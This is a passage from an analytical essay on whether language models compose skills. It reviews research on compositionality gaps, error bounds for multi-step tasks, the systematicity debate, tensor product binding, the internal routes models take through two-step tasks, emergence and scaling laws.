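He and colleagues also proved a limit on how often the whole can fail, given the error rate on single operations. Call each combination of an operation and its input a situation. Let $q(c)$ be the share of situation $c$ in the single-operation training, and let $\mu_t(c)$ be the probability that the model faces $c$ at step $t$ of the whole task, if it has made no mistake so far. If $\epsilon$ is the model's average error rate on the single operations and the task has $T$ steps, then

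$$P(\text{whole fails}) \le C\,\epsilon, \qquad C = \max_c \frac{\mu_1(c)+\dots+\mu_T(c)}{q(c)}.$$

The factor $C$ measures how well the training covered the situations that arise partway through a task. It is never less than $T$, and it equals $T$ when every situation appears in the training in the same proportion as in the whole task. In that case, a task with ten steps and a 1% error rate fails at most 10% of the time.

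If one situation arises once in every task but makes up only 1% of the training examples, when an even match would be 10%, then $C$ is at least 100 and the limit on failure is 100%, which is no guarantee. A model could get that situation wrong every time, and so fail every whole task, while still having an error rate of only 1% on single operations.

Good coverage doesn't make errors independent, either. He and colleagues give the example of a model that must insert the numbers from 1 to $T$ in order and always gets the last insertion wrong. With ten numbers, it gets 90% of the insertions right, so the $p^n$ formula would predict success on about 35% of whole tasks, but the model fails all of them.

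The guarantee can fail entirely on branching tasks, where two different operations are ready at the same time and the model must choose which to do first. Training on single operations never includes such a choice, so $q(c)$ is zero. The limit then doesn't apply, and a model with perfect accuracy at every single operation could still fail the whole task.

The proof also assumes that a model is equally likely to make a mistake in a given situation whether that situation comes up alone or in the middle of a longer task. He and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the result optimistic. In Zhao's arithmetic experiments, models did worse at the same steps when the task was longer, so the assumption can fail.

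A model's success rate on whole tasks can limit how often it fails at a part. If a mistake at the first step always ruins the task, then every first-step mistake is also a failure of the whole. A model that completes 90% of its tasks can therefore get the first step wrong at most 10% of the time, however many steps the tasks have.

But this argument covers only the situations in which tasks begin. If every task started with an empty tree, success would guarantee only that the model can usually insert an item into an empty tree. In the array example and others like it, tasks started from structures that already held several items, so their first steps resembled the single-operation tests. The argument also fails for a model that notices and corrects its mistakes, because such a model can complete most tasks despite frequent errors. So the mathematics gives a reason for the asymmetry but doesn't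 determine how large it should be.

### The order in which models learn

If skill at a whole task depends on skill at its parts, a model should generally learn the parts first. Liu and colleagues studied simple and composite tasks and found this order in 54 of 76 comparisons. Different models also learned the tasks in a similar order. The researchers ranked the tasks by when each model first reached 80% accuracy and compared the rankings for 45 pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order, and the lowest was 0.64. Copying came early in every model, followed by simple changes such as capitalizing letters, then grammatical changes, then translation, and finally harder tasks.

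The agreement depends on using a fixed threshold. When the researchers instead recorded when each model reached a given fraction of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and to below 0.1 for some pairs of models. They point out that a weak model can reach that fraction while still doing very badly at the task. For example, a model whose best score is 4% reaches half of it at 2%. This is a fair reason to use a fixed threshold, but a shared order could then mean only that some tasks are harder than others for every model.

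Arithmetic also accounts for much of the expected order, in which a model masters the parts before the whole. If a model gets each of two parts right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets the whole right only 64% of the time. The whole reaches 80% when each part reaches about 89%. The parts would therefore reach 80% first even if learning them didn't help the model learn the whole.

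To find out whether practice on the parts helps with the whole, researchers have to train some models without that practice. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark did this in their experiment with odd and even numbers of ones, and no network learned the large task without practicing the smaller tasks. Liu and colleagues only observed models that other developers had trained on ordinary data.

In the other 22 cases, the whole came before one or both of its parts, but the tests don't show that the model learned the whole without the parts. All the cases in which the whole came before both parts involve giving a first letter. The simple version of this task asks for the first letter of a phrase such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composite versions ask for the first letter of a single word after translating it or changing its case. A model might find a single word easier, so the simple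 version doesn't test quite the same ability that the composite versions need.

A model can also answer some composite questions correctly without doing every step. One asks for the first letter of the Spanish word for "hello". The answer is *h*, for *hola*, but a model that skipped the translation would also answer *h*. Such coincidences might not be common enough to raise a model's score to 80%, but they make the composite task easier than it appears.

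Some of the 54 may also be exceptions that the comparisons were too coarse to detect. The researchers checked each model about once every 20 billion training tokens, and if a part and a whole first reached the threshold at the same check, they counted the pair as being in the expected order, even though the whole may have come first.

Liu and colleagues say that they chose how to divide the tasks, and that a model may divide them differently or not at all. If a model succeeds at the whole task before one of its parts, then that part, as the researchers tested it, wasn't a precondition for the whole. Success at the parts first, which is the expected order, doesn't prove that the model solves the whole by performing those parts.

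Another of their results addresses more directly whether skill at the parts determines skill at the whole. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activity while it was answering correctly. They then predicted how accuracy on a composite task would change during training, using the accuracy curves of tasks with similar activity. The predictions were off by about 11 percentage points on average when they could draw on both simple and composite tasks, and by about 24 points when they could draw only on simple ones.

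Composite tasks therefore seem to have something in common that isn't apparent from their parts. But part of the difference may arise simply because removing the composite tasks also removes the tasks most similar to the one in question. For example, the curve for putting a plural in capitals is a natural basis for predicting the curve for putting "running" in capitals.

### When examples of the parts get in the way

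Seeing more examples of the parts can even make a model worse at the whole. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave models examples in the prompt, without changing their weights. In one task, an asterisk before two words means "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after them means "swap the words", so "Rich Humble" with both signs should become "Proud Poor". The prompt contained examples of each operation alone and a few of the two combined.

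Adding examples of the single operations to the prompt usually lowered accuracy on combined questions, although adding combined examples raised it. Llama 13B's accuracy on combined questions fell by 7.5% on average when the number of examples of each single operation rose from 2 to 30, and most of the 12 models showed the same trend. When the models failed, they had often performed only one of the two operations. The more examples of an operation the prompt contained, the more likely the model was to perform only that one.

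Extra combined examples also made the models less accurate on questions that needed a single operation. By contrast, He and colleagues found that training on sequences preserves or improves performance on single operations. Training changes a model's weights, whereas examples in a prompt mostly affect which existing skills the model applies, so a result about one may not hold for the other.

Spera's model of agents assumes that adding something to a system never takes away anything it had. That assumption fails here if we count what the AI models do rather than what they could do with a better prompt. They had the skills for both operations all along, but more examples of one operation made them less likely to use both.

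The extra examples didn't show where they belonged in the whole task, so Liu, Xu and colleagues rewrote every example with numbered steps. Examples of finding opposites gave the starting words and the result after one operation, with question marks in place of the final answer. Examples of swapping had question marks in place of the starting words. In a test with many single-operation examples and only two combined ones, rewriting every example raised average accuracy across the 12 models from 64% to 73%. Showing the intermediate result only in the combined examples raised it to 67%. Rewriting every example didn't help every model, and Llama 2 7B got slightly worse.

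Their mathematical analysis explains why labels could be useful. Suppose a learner has to identify which of $H$ possible operations comes at each of $T$ steps. If it treats the whole sequence as one unknown rule, the number of examples it needs grows roughly with $T \ln H$. If it knows which step each example illustrates, the number of examples it needs per step grows only with $\ln H + \ln T$. With ten steps and 100 possible operations, the first expression is about 46 and the second, which is per step, is about 7. The analysis shows that some learning method could achieve this, but not that language models do.

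None of the models was among the strongest available in 2025, and the symbols were artificial. Larger models may be better at working out where an example belongs. But the result fits the definition of composition as including how the components are connected, because a model can have every part and still lack the information about how they fit together.

### How reliable the simplest parts are

Most of these experiments treat the parts as easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably recent models answer easy questions. Each of its 544 questions tests one elementary skill, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

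The best five models got 96 to 98% of their single answers right. The researchers estimated that if these models answered all four questions in a family four times each, they would get every answer right 86% of the time on average, with a range from 80.5 to 92.4%. They got at least one answer right in every family, so they did not lack the skills altogether. The weakest models were far less consistent, and in the worst case the difference between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 80 percentage points.

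Sixteen independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being right, would all be right only 61% of the time. Since the best models did much better than this, their mistakes must be concentrated on certain questions. Tests of visual perception produced 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on these tests than on text.

The consistency score is strict. If a model gets one question in a family wrong once in six attempts and makes no other mistakes in that family, it scores 33% for the family, because only a third of the possible sets of four answers to that question contain no errors.

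The questions are also a biased sample of easy ones, because the researchers kept only those that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often models fail at simple things in general. Individual people answered 90.8% of the retained starting questions correctly, less than the best models did in a single attempt across the full set. Nobody measured how consistent people would be over repeated attempts.

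Kelly and colleagues contrast these lapses with achievements such as a gold-medal performance at the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest for university students. Such achievements are limited evidence of skill at the parts. Solving a programming problem, however hard, provides no evidence that a system can count mugs in a picture, because the problem doesn't require it. Even for the skills the problem does require, a correct program shows only that the system applied them correctly in the end, perhaps after many failed attempts.

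Current evidence suggests that skill carries over more readily from wholes to parts than from parts to wholes. It is well established that a model can be skilled at the parts of a task and still fail at the whole, because studies of many models and kinds of task have found failures that persist under better grading and stricter checks. The loss ranges from almost nothing on two-step arithmetic to more than half on some factual questions. The evidence that training on wholes also teaches the parts is weaker. It comes mainly from small models and artificial tasks, and it covers only parts that the whole task actually uses.

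## Whether combining ideas requires parts with fixed meanings

If a model can answer both halves of a question but not the whole, perhaps its knowledge doesn't consist of parts that it can reuse. This is an old objection to neural networks. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that these networks, then called connectionist models, lack the structure that thinking requires. They defended the "classical" view that thinking means rearranging symbols by rules, roughly as a computer program does.

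### Thoughts that come in families

A traveller can memorise a phrase-book sentence meaning "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and still not know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like this. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity and argue that thought has it too, even in animals. They doubt that anyone will find an animal that can learn to choose pictures in which a square is larger than a triangle, but can't learn to choose pictures in which a triangle is larger than a square.

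Their argument runs as follows:

1. Whoever can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind must explain it.
3. The best explanation is that both thoughts contain the same parts in a different arrangement.
4. Each part must mean about the same in both thoughts. Otherwise, grasping one would not help with grasping the other.
5. Neural networks have no such parts. They have nodes with links between them, and a node for one thought doesn't imply that there is a node for the other.
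6. The mind is therefore not a neural network at the level of thoughts, although a network could serve as the hardware for a mind made of symbols.

The fourth step applies the preservation assumption to thought. "John" keeps its meaning from one sentence to the next, much as a coil keeps its inductance from one circuit to the next. The classical view also makes meaning compositional in Reich's sense, because one can compute a sentence's meaning from the meanings of its words. The operation that joins the words has to take their order into account, since our two sentences use the same words.

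Idioms are an exception that supports the argument, because idioms aren't systematic and their words don't keep their usual meanings. Knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help anyone understand that a man who kicked the bucket has died, and someone can know this idiom without knowing any related expression.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also argue from logic. If turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. The conclusion follows only if "slower than" is the same relation each time. If its meaning were merely similar each time, someone would have to explain what kind of similarity makes the conclusion certain, and they knew of no proposal that did. This is guarantee transfer again, because true premises guarantee a true conclusion as long as the words in them keep their meanings.

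The third and fifth steps are the weakest. The third infers the best available explanation, so it is less convincing if someone finds another explanation. The fifth applies to networks in which each node stands for a whole thought, but networks don't have to work that way. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that researchers had already made numerous attempts to represent structure in networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

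*Connectionism and the language of thought* sets out the resulting dilemma before disputing it. A network either associates only unstructured items, and so can't account for much of thinking, or processes structured ones, and so merely implements the classical theory. Fodor and Pylyshyn add that it isn't enough for a network to happen to be systematic. Engineers could add a node for "the girl loves John" whenever they add one for "John loves the girl", but a theory has to explain why minds are always systematic.

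### Storing a sentence in one grid of numbers

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, began as a response to this attack. The method separates the roles in a structure, such as lover and loved, from the fillers that occupy them, such as John and the girl. Each role and each filler is a vector, which here means a list of numbers giving the activity of a group of units. For example, let

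$$\text{John}=(1,2),\quad \text{girl}=(3,1),\quad \text{lover}=(1,1),\quad \text{loved}=(1,-1).$$

To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role. The result is a grid called a tensor product. To represent the whole structure, one adds the grids together. "John loves the girl" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix},$$

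where the first grid binds John to the role of lover and the second binds the girl to the role of loved. "The girl loves John" gives a different grid, with 4 and 2 in the top row and 3 and −1 in the bottom row. (The verb could fill a third role, but that would need longer role vectors.)

To find the lover, we multiply each row by the lover vector entry by entry, add the products and divide by two. The top row gives $(4-2)/2=1$ and the bottom row gives $(3+1)/2=2$, which together form the vector for John. The same steps with the loved vector give $(4+2)/2=3$ and $(3-1)/2=1$, which form the vector for the girl.

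This exact recovery is possible whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If the role vectors overlap, however, using one of them to recover what is in its role also brings in part of what is in the others. If lover were $(1,0)$ and loved were $(0.6,0.8)$, using the lover vector would recover John plus 0.6 of the girl, or $(2.8,2.6)$. Using $(1,-0.75)$ instead would recover John exactly, because it cancels whatever is in the loved role.

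If there are more roles than numbers in each role vector, exact recovery is impossible, but the errors grow gradually. Smolensky calculates that random role vectors of length one, each with $N$ numbers, overlap on average by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi (N-1)}}.$$

This is 0.08 for 100 numbers and 0.008 for 10,000. The expected interference from the other roles reaches the size of the wanted pattern at about 13 roles for 100 numbers and 126 for 10,000. The estimate is conservative because it adds the errors as if they never cancelled. The main drawback is size, because combining a filler of 100 numbers with a role of 100 numbers takes a grid of 10,000 units.

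In this scheme, John has the same vector in both sentences, so the fourth step of the classical argument holds. But none of the four numbers in the grid stands for John. Each number mixes contributions from both people, much as a neuron in a trained network can take part in many features. The whole grid preserves the meaning in a recoverable pattern, though no single unit has a fixed meaning.

Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that such a network merely implements symbols. Smolensky wants more than that, because a network that only imitated a symbolic program would be just as brittle. On this view, rules about symbols only approximate what the network does. Smolensky had also doubted that a network represents a word the same way in every context. For instance, subtracting "can without coffee" from "can with coffee" would leave a different pattern for coffee than the same subtraction with a tree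 or a man in place of the can. Fodor and Pylyshyn quote this example and reply with the one about turtles and Ferraris.

With tensor products, a network can bind any filler to any role, so it can represent both sentences. This shows that a network can be systematic, but it doesn't explain why a network would become systematic by itself, because a designer supplies the binding operation. A trained network might learn a similar operation or something quite different.

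### Learning to combine

Training can supply the missing pressure to combine familiar parts in new ways. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a standard network on a constantly changing stream of tasks that required it to do this.

To see why this might work, suppose one task gives examples in which "zib" means a red dot, "lom" means a blue dot, and "zib tak" means three red dots. The network must work out that "lom tak" means three blue dots. In the next task, "zib" means something else, so memorising its meaning is useless. Inferring each word's meaning from the examples and using it in a new combination helps in every task. This is meta-learning, or learning how to learn. ICREA's *Can neural networks learn fast, like children do?*, where Baroni describes the work, gives a more natural example, in which a network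 that knows "twice" and learns the new verb "to tiktok" can immediately understand "to tiktok twice".

Lake and Baroni compared seven models and found that symbolic models were perfectly systematic but rigid, while other networks were flexible but unsystematic. Only the network with the new training was both systematic and flexible enough to resemble people. It also improved on several standard tests of recombination. Devitt, writing for New York University, reports that it did as well as the human participants, and in some cases better. It also beat GPT-4, but that comparison is three years old and is weak evidence about current models.

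In this kind of training, a word keeps its meaning within a task but not from one task to the next. The weights therefore can't store what "zib" means, only a procedure for finding its meaning in each task's examples and using it.

This training partly meets the demand for a mechanism, because it rewards systematic behaviour and penalises gaps. But the researchers built the tasks around combinations, so the regularity was already in the data. Training also tends to produce systematic behaviour but doesn't guarantee it. A classicist could add that the network may have learned to implement symbols, and its answers alone can't show whether it has.

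It is less clear why language models, which train on ordinary text, should learn to combine ideas in this way. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* distinguishes between learning from examples in the prompt and learning by changing weights. It reports that a network can recombine ideas by the first method even when the second fails, and that large language models show the same ability. It discusses the suggestion that predicting the next word amounts to meta-learning at sufficient scale. For example, a story that introduces a character called Zib will use the name again in sentences nobody has written before.

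### A library of reusable operations

The fixed parts may also be operations instead of word meanings. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) proposes building general ability from a small library of "primitives", minimal units that a system can use in many settings. Some primitives represent things in the world, such as objects and states. Others are computational steps, such as comparing two things, finding the nearest item or checking a result.

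Let $P$ be the set of primitives and $C$ the ways of combining them, such as sequencing, branching or repeating. As in Spera's model of agents, the closure $\mathcal{L}(P,C)$ is everything reachable from $P$ using $C$. For example, starting from zero and repeatedly adding one gives all the counting numbers. Momennejad and Raileanu acknowledge that an infinite closure is easy to get. The hard problem is finding the smallest library whose closure covers the tasks that matter.

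They propose to train a network to predict the next primitive in a solution, as a language model predicts the next token. At each step, the loss would be the negative logarithm of the joint probability the network gave to the right primitive and the right way of combining, given the earlier steps and the current environment. A further penalty would discourage the network from inventing a special operation where a combination of existing ones would do.

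The library grows when the system stores a recurring sequence as a new primitive. In navigation, the sequence might be to calculate a distance, compare it with a limit and then choose a direction. Storing the sequence doesn't add anything to the closure, because the system could already carry out each step, but it makes solutions much easier to find. With ten primitives, there are a million possible sequences of six steps. If the right one consists of the same three-step sequence twice, adding that sequence to the library makes the solution one of only 121 possible pairs. A system could therefore gain many practical abilities without any new basic ones. Enlarging the closure requires a primitive that the old ones can't produce, or a new way of combining them.

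The framework keeps a version of the preservation assumption, because a primitive has to play the same role in unrelated tasks, but it treats this as something to measure. Momennejad and Raileanu suggest counting how many kinds of task use a primitive, removing it to see which abilities fail, and transplanting it from one task to another. They cite an experiment by Lippl and colleagues, who extracted patterns for primitive operations from a language model while it planned a route between cities. When they added one of these patterns to the model's activity during other problems, such as competition mathematics, its answers reliably showed the same operation.

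That is good evidence that some operations carry over from one task to another. It doesn't show that models ordinarily solve problems by combining such operations, or that the combinations give right answers. The framework is a proposal without experiments, and it leaves open whether its training would take less compute than predicting tokens. It places composition at one end of a spectrum and memorisation at the other, rather than treating all intelligence as compositional.

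### Two routes to the same answer

Both ends of that spectrum seem to exist within a single language model. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, studied 18 two-step tasks, such as going from a film to its director and then to the director's birth year. In their notation, the first step turns $x$ into $f(x)$, and the second turns that into $g(f(x))$. Each prompt gave ten examples of starting points and final answers, followed by a new starting point, without naming the steps.

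They first confirmed that the compositionality gap persists. They measure it as a share of only the questions for which a model can do both steps separately, so their figures are higher than they would be as a share of all questions. For the three-billion-parameter Llama 3, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% across tasks. They then compared more models on four tasks with 100 questions each.

| Comparison | Gap for the first model | Gap for the second model |
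|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

The gap shrank as models grew, but each increase in size helped less than the one before. It didn't shrink between Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and the 405-billion version trained to follow instructions. Reasoning before answering helped more in OpenAI's models than in DeepSeek's, though OpenAI hasn't published enough about o4-mini to show why. Part of the difficulty was working out what the examples had in common. When the prompt stated the steps, as in "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster with size, but it generally didn't disappear.

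To see how models reach their correct answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the middle answer inside the network. They used the logit lens, which converts the network's running total at an intermediate layer into scores for words. The network normally does this conversion only at the end. The middle answer gets a score of 1 if it ranks first at some layer, 1/2 if it ranks second, and 1/10 if it ranks tenth.

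When Llama 3 had to give the Spanish for the opposite of "bogus", the English opposite, "authentic", typically appeared before the Spanish "auténtico". When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, there was usually no sign of the director before the year appeared. The middle answer's best score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 in 82% of all the examples, so the model generally seemed either to work out the middle answer or to skip it. Tasks of the same form could also differ. One task was to add 10 and double, and another was to add 100 and double, but only one of them showed clear signs of a middle result.

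The choice of route was only weakly related to accuracy. Across the 12 tasks with enough correct answers to analyse, the strength of the middle answer accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy ($r^2 = 0.22$). With so few tasks, a link this weak could easily be chance. In four other models, $r^2$ ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. The middle answer also often appeared when the model got the final answer wrong.

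A word that shows up inside a network may play no part in the calculation, so Khandelwal and Pavlick also altered the network's internal activity. They copied the activity from a run translating one word's opposite into German, at the point where the middle answer was strongest, and inserted it into a run translating another word's opposite into Spanish. The Spanish run's original answer became much weaker, and the Spanish translation of the German run's opposite became somewhat stronger. Since that Spanish word wasn't the answer in either run, the network must have used the transplanted middle answer. The effect was smaller in tasks about companies. In the arithmetic tasks, the transplant mostly carried over the other run's final answer, which doesn't show that the network used a middle answer.

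### How the embedding space predicts the route

A language model represents each input token by a vector called its embedding. At the end, it uses another set of vectors to score the possible next tokens. Suppose three inputs have the vectors $(1,2)$, $(3,1)$ and $(2,4)$, and their correct answers have the vectors $(5,3)$, $(7,2)$ and $(6,5)$. Adding $(4,1)$ to each input's vector gives its answer's vector. A network that has learned this shift, which mathematicians call a translation, can get from the question to the answer in one step, even if people would describe the task as two steps.

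For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick found the best single shift for 100 examples and tested how well it fitted the rest. The better the shift fitted, the weaker the signs of a middle answer, with an $r^2$ of 0.65 across tasks. The average for the five models they tested was 0.66. The correlation was weaker when they looked for the middle answer with another method ($r^2=0.30$), so its strength depends partly on the method. It is also only a correlation, and something else about a task, such as how often training texts mention the question and the answer together, might produce both a good shift and a direct route.

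Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model's basic parts are whatever it has learned to represent well in training, and that it combines parts only when it has no such representation for the whole. "The birth year of a film's director" could be a single part for the model, even though it looks composite to us. If so, researchers can't tell from the wording of a task whether a model that fails it has failed to combine parts.

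### Whether direct answers are only memorised

A classicist can accept all of this and reply that direct answers are memorised shortcuts that work for familiar combinations, but that reliable answers to new ones still require real constituents. A simple count shows why this view is attractive. Suppose there are 100 relations that lead to a person, such as "director of", and 100 that lead from a person to something else, such as "birth year of". A system that computes the middle answer needs to learn 200 relations, while one that always answers directly needs to learn 10,000 combinations and has no basis for answering any it never learned.

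A direct route that relies on a shift isn't quite "memorised", since one vector works for many questions, including those that weren't used to fit it. But all these films and words probably appeared in the model's training data, so the result shows a regularity in what the model had already learned, not an ability to answer questions about something new. For example, a film's embedding might reflect when the film was made, which would narrow down the director's birth year without identifying the director.

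The weak relationship between route and accuracy doesn't refute the classicist either, because the tasks mostly use well-known facts, for which shortcuts should work. A fair test would compare the two routes on combinations that are missing from the training data. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect the route through the middle answer to generalise better, but they didn't test this.

Redhardt and colleagues came closer to such a test when they found that scale helped ordinary networks handle new combinations of modules. In the networks that succeeded, the researchers could also identify a task's modules by applying a linear formula to the network's internal activity. This supports a modest version of the classical view, in which something corresponding to the parts is present when recombination works. It also counts against the claim that neural networks have no such parts, because these networks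 had no built-in symbols. It is harder to say whether the networks needed those patterns to succeed, since researchers may be able to read a pattern that the network doesn't use.

Fodor and Pylyshyn correctly predicted that networks would have gaps that people don't have. Even the largest Llama 3 model failed on 39% of the combinations whose individual steps it could do. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks were a poor model of the human mind. But such gaps don't rule out broad competence, because competence over many tasks is an average, and shortcuts that work on familiar combinations raise that average as much as any other method.

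Fixed meanings don't guarantee correct answers. Most people struggle with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", although they know every word and the rules for joining them. Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute such failures to limited memory and attention, and argue that the underlying knowledge is still systematic. By the same reasoning, a language model could have constituents with fixed meanings and still fail at a long combination, so a compositionality gap alone doesn't prove that it lacks them.

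## Whether measures of the whole system can explain general ability

Physicists can often predict what a gas or liquid will do without knowing anything about any particular molecule. A litre of air at room temperature contains about $2.5\times10^{22}$ molecules, and a full description would need six numbers for each, three for position and three for velocity. But if a piston slowly halves the volume while the temperature stays the same, the pressure doubles, wherever the molecules are. The equations of fluid flow predict how water moves through a pipe from its density, pressure and average velocity at each place.

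Coarse-graining replaces many detailed variables with a few that still predict how the system behaves. In a gas, for example, it requires no guarantee about any molecule, because individual differences average out. If molecules move independently, the number in a litre of open air typically varies by only about six parts in a trillion.

Let $x$ be the detailed state of a system, $F$ the rule that turns it into the next state, and $\pi$ the operation that reduces a detailed state to a few variables. These variables are sufficient if there is a rule $G$ such that, for every state,

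$$\pi(F(x)) = G(\pi(x)).$$

A short description works when following every detail and then summarising gives the same result as summarising first and applying the simpler rule. If every cell in a dish divides once an hour, the number of cells is enough to predict the number an hour later, so 10 cells will become 20. But if some cells never divide, 10 cells could become any number from 10 to 20, and we need to count the two kinds separately. Whether a short description works therefore depends on the system as well as on how much detail we want to ignore.

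A few variables might explain a language model's general ability without any guarantees about its weights or skills, if they could describe the model as a whole the way pressure describes a gas.

### Emergence as a shorter description

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that emergence requires a new, shorter description of a system that still predicts what it does, and that a surprising jump in performance is neither necessary nor sufficient. Fluids have a simpler description without any such jump. A program may suddenly start working when someone adds its last loop, but nothing has emerged.

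This differs both from Wei and colleagues' definition, which compares small models with large ones, and from Reich's, which compares a whole with its parts. Krakauer and colleagues say that the term typically applies when at least some of these five conditions hold:

- *Scaling.* Adding more components produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
- *Criticality.* The system changes rapidly, as water does when it freezes, and its new organisation needs a new description.
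- *Compression.* The system uses a compressed internal representation to work more accurately or efficiently.
- *Novel bases.* The system finds a small internal "alphabet" from which it can build up many patterns.
- *Generalisation.* Abilities from one task help with different tasks.

Test scores alone can't establish most of these, because they don't show how a system is organised inside.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, as in a gas or a crystal, many similar parts following simple rules produce complex behaviour. Language models show "knowledge-in" emergence, in which a system absorbs order from a complex environment. Training adjusts each weight individually to fit an enormous amount of human writing, so a model's abilities may come from the text rather than from any new organisation of its parts. In the extreme case, a model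 could have a separate internal variable for every regularity in the world, and no shorter description of the model would exist.

Knowledge-in systems can still show emergence. Birds in a flock follow evolved rules about keeping their distance, matching direction and staying together, and the flock avoids obstacles. But anyone who claims emergence in such a system has to identify both the local mechanism and the simpler description of the whole.

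The article discusses partial evidence of this sort in neural networks. Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, formed an internal representation of the board. That would be an impressive compression, but a later study argued that the representation was closer to a "bag of heuristics", and the evidence that the network used it to choose moves was weak. Krakauer and colleagues find unpublished work by Guth and Ménard more persuasive. In a type of network common in image processing, the statistical pattern of the weights changed in kind just as the network's error reached a turning point.

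They conclude that language models show emergent capability at best, and that emergent *intelligence* remains unproven. By intelligence, they mean solving a broad range of problems with a few compact concepts, or doing "more with less". For example, a physicist can use the inverse-square law for gravity, electric forces and sound, changing little more than the names of the quantities. A calculator has many efficient procedures, but it can't draw an analogy between them or adapt one for a new purpose. They suspect that language models are more like a vast collection of calculators, which do "more with more".

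One argument by Krakauer and colleagues is less convincing. They cite an experiment in which people and monkeys learned associations between symbols and developed a similar pattern of brain activity. The monkeys needed laborious training, while a sentence of instruction could produce the pattern in people within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated this kind of emergence through instruction in a language model. But a sentence in a prompt can also change a model's behaviour immediately, without any training. They can still fairly ask for evidence that the instruction reorganises the model's internal activity in a comparable way.

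### The verdict after the proofs of 2026

The article appeared before 2026, when AI systems began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. At least for mathematics, these results answer Krakauer and colleagues' worry that apparent abilities might rest on memorised examples, because an open problem has no known solution to memorise. They also make the comparison with calculators much less apt, since a calculator carries out procedures that its designers already know will work, and nobody had such a procedure for these problems.

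The results don't settle whether the models used compact concepts. Krakauer and colleagues expected many of the models' capabilities to exceed those of people, and suggested that some problems may require brute force. A finished proof also doesn't show how many concepts a model used to find it.

The verdict thus holds mainly because of how it defines intelligence. Someone who values efficiency can still decline to call a system intelligent if it needs vast resources to solve hard problems. But if general intelligence means competence over a broad and open-ended range of tasks, an inefficient system can still have it.

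Evidence of compact concepts would have to come from inside a model. Suppose researchers suspect that a model has a single internal representation of the inverse-square law. They could look for a pattern of activity that appears in problems about gravity, light and electric charge. If they are right, altering the pattern should change the answers in all three subjects as if the law had changed, for example to an inverse-cube law. They should also be able to use the pattern to predict the model's answers to unfamiliar problems, including its mistakes.

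The experiment by Lippl and colleagues, which transferred patterns from route planning to competition mathematics, comes fairly close to such a test. But finding a few reusable patterns would not show that the model as a whole is economical. To show that, researchers would have to find that a modest number of internal variables predicts most of what the model does, and that this number grows much more slowly than the range of problems the model can solve. If ten times as many kinds of problem required ten times as many variables, the model would not be economical in this sense.

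### Scaling laws as a description of the whole

Scaling laws already describe language models compactly, predicting loss from a model's size and training data without using its billions of individual weights. But they can explain a model's abilities only if loss also predicts what the model can do.

Loss is sometimes a good coarse variable, in that once we know a model's loss, details such as its size and the amount of text it was trained on add little to a prediction of how well it performs. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites several studies, including one by Du and colleagues, in which models that differed in these details tended to perform equally well if they had the same loss.

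In the best case, performance $y$ on a task follows a simple curve,

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b,$$

where $x$ is the loss on a chosen sample of text and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants fitted to smaller models. Lourie and colleagues checked how often this works by re-examining 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, was too noisy to predict or showed no trend.

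The text used to measure loss also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. The models trained on RedPajama seemed to reach good performance sooner when they measured loss on text from C4, but the models trained on C4 seemed better when they measured it on computer code in 100 programming languages. Loss is therefore less like temperature than it first appears, because two reasonable ways of measuring it can rank the training data differently.

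The 39% figure also depends on the set-up. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten tasks that appeared in two studies and highlighted three whose trends differed. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance changed direction in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, and the studies used different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models, which had at most a billion parameters, covered too narrow a range of loss. Some of the irregular tasks may therefore have been too hard for most of the models tested, and larger models might show a trend.

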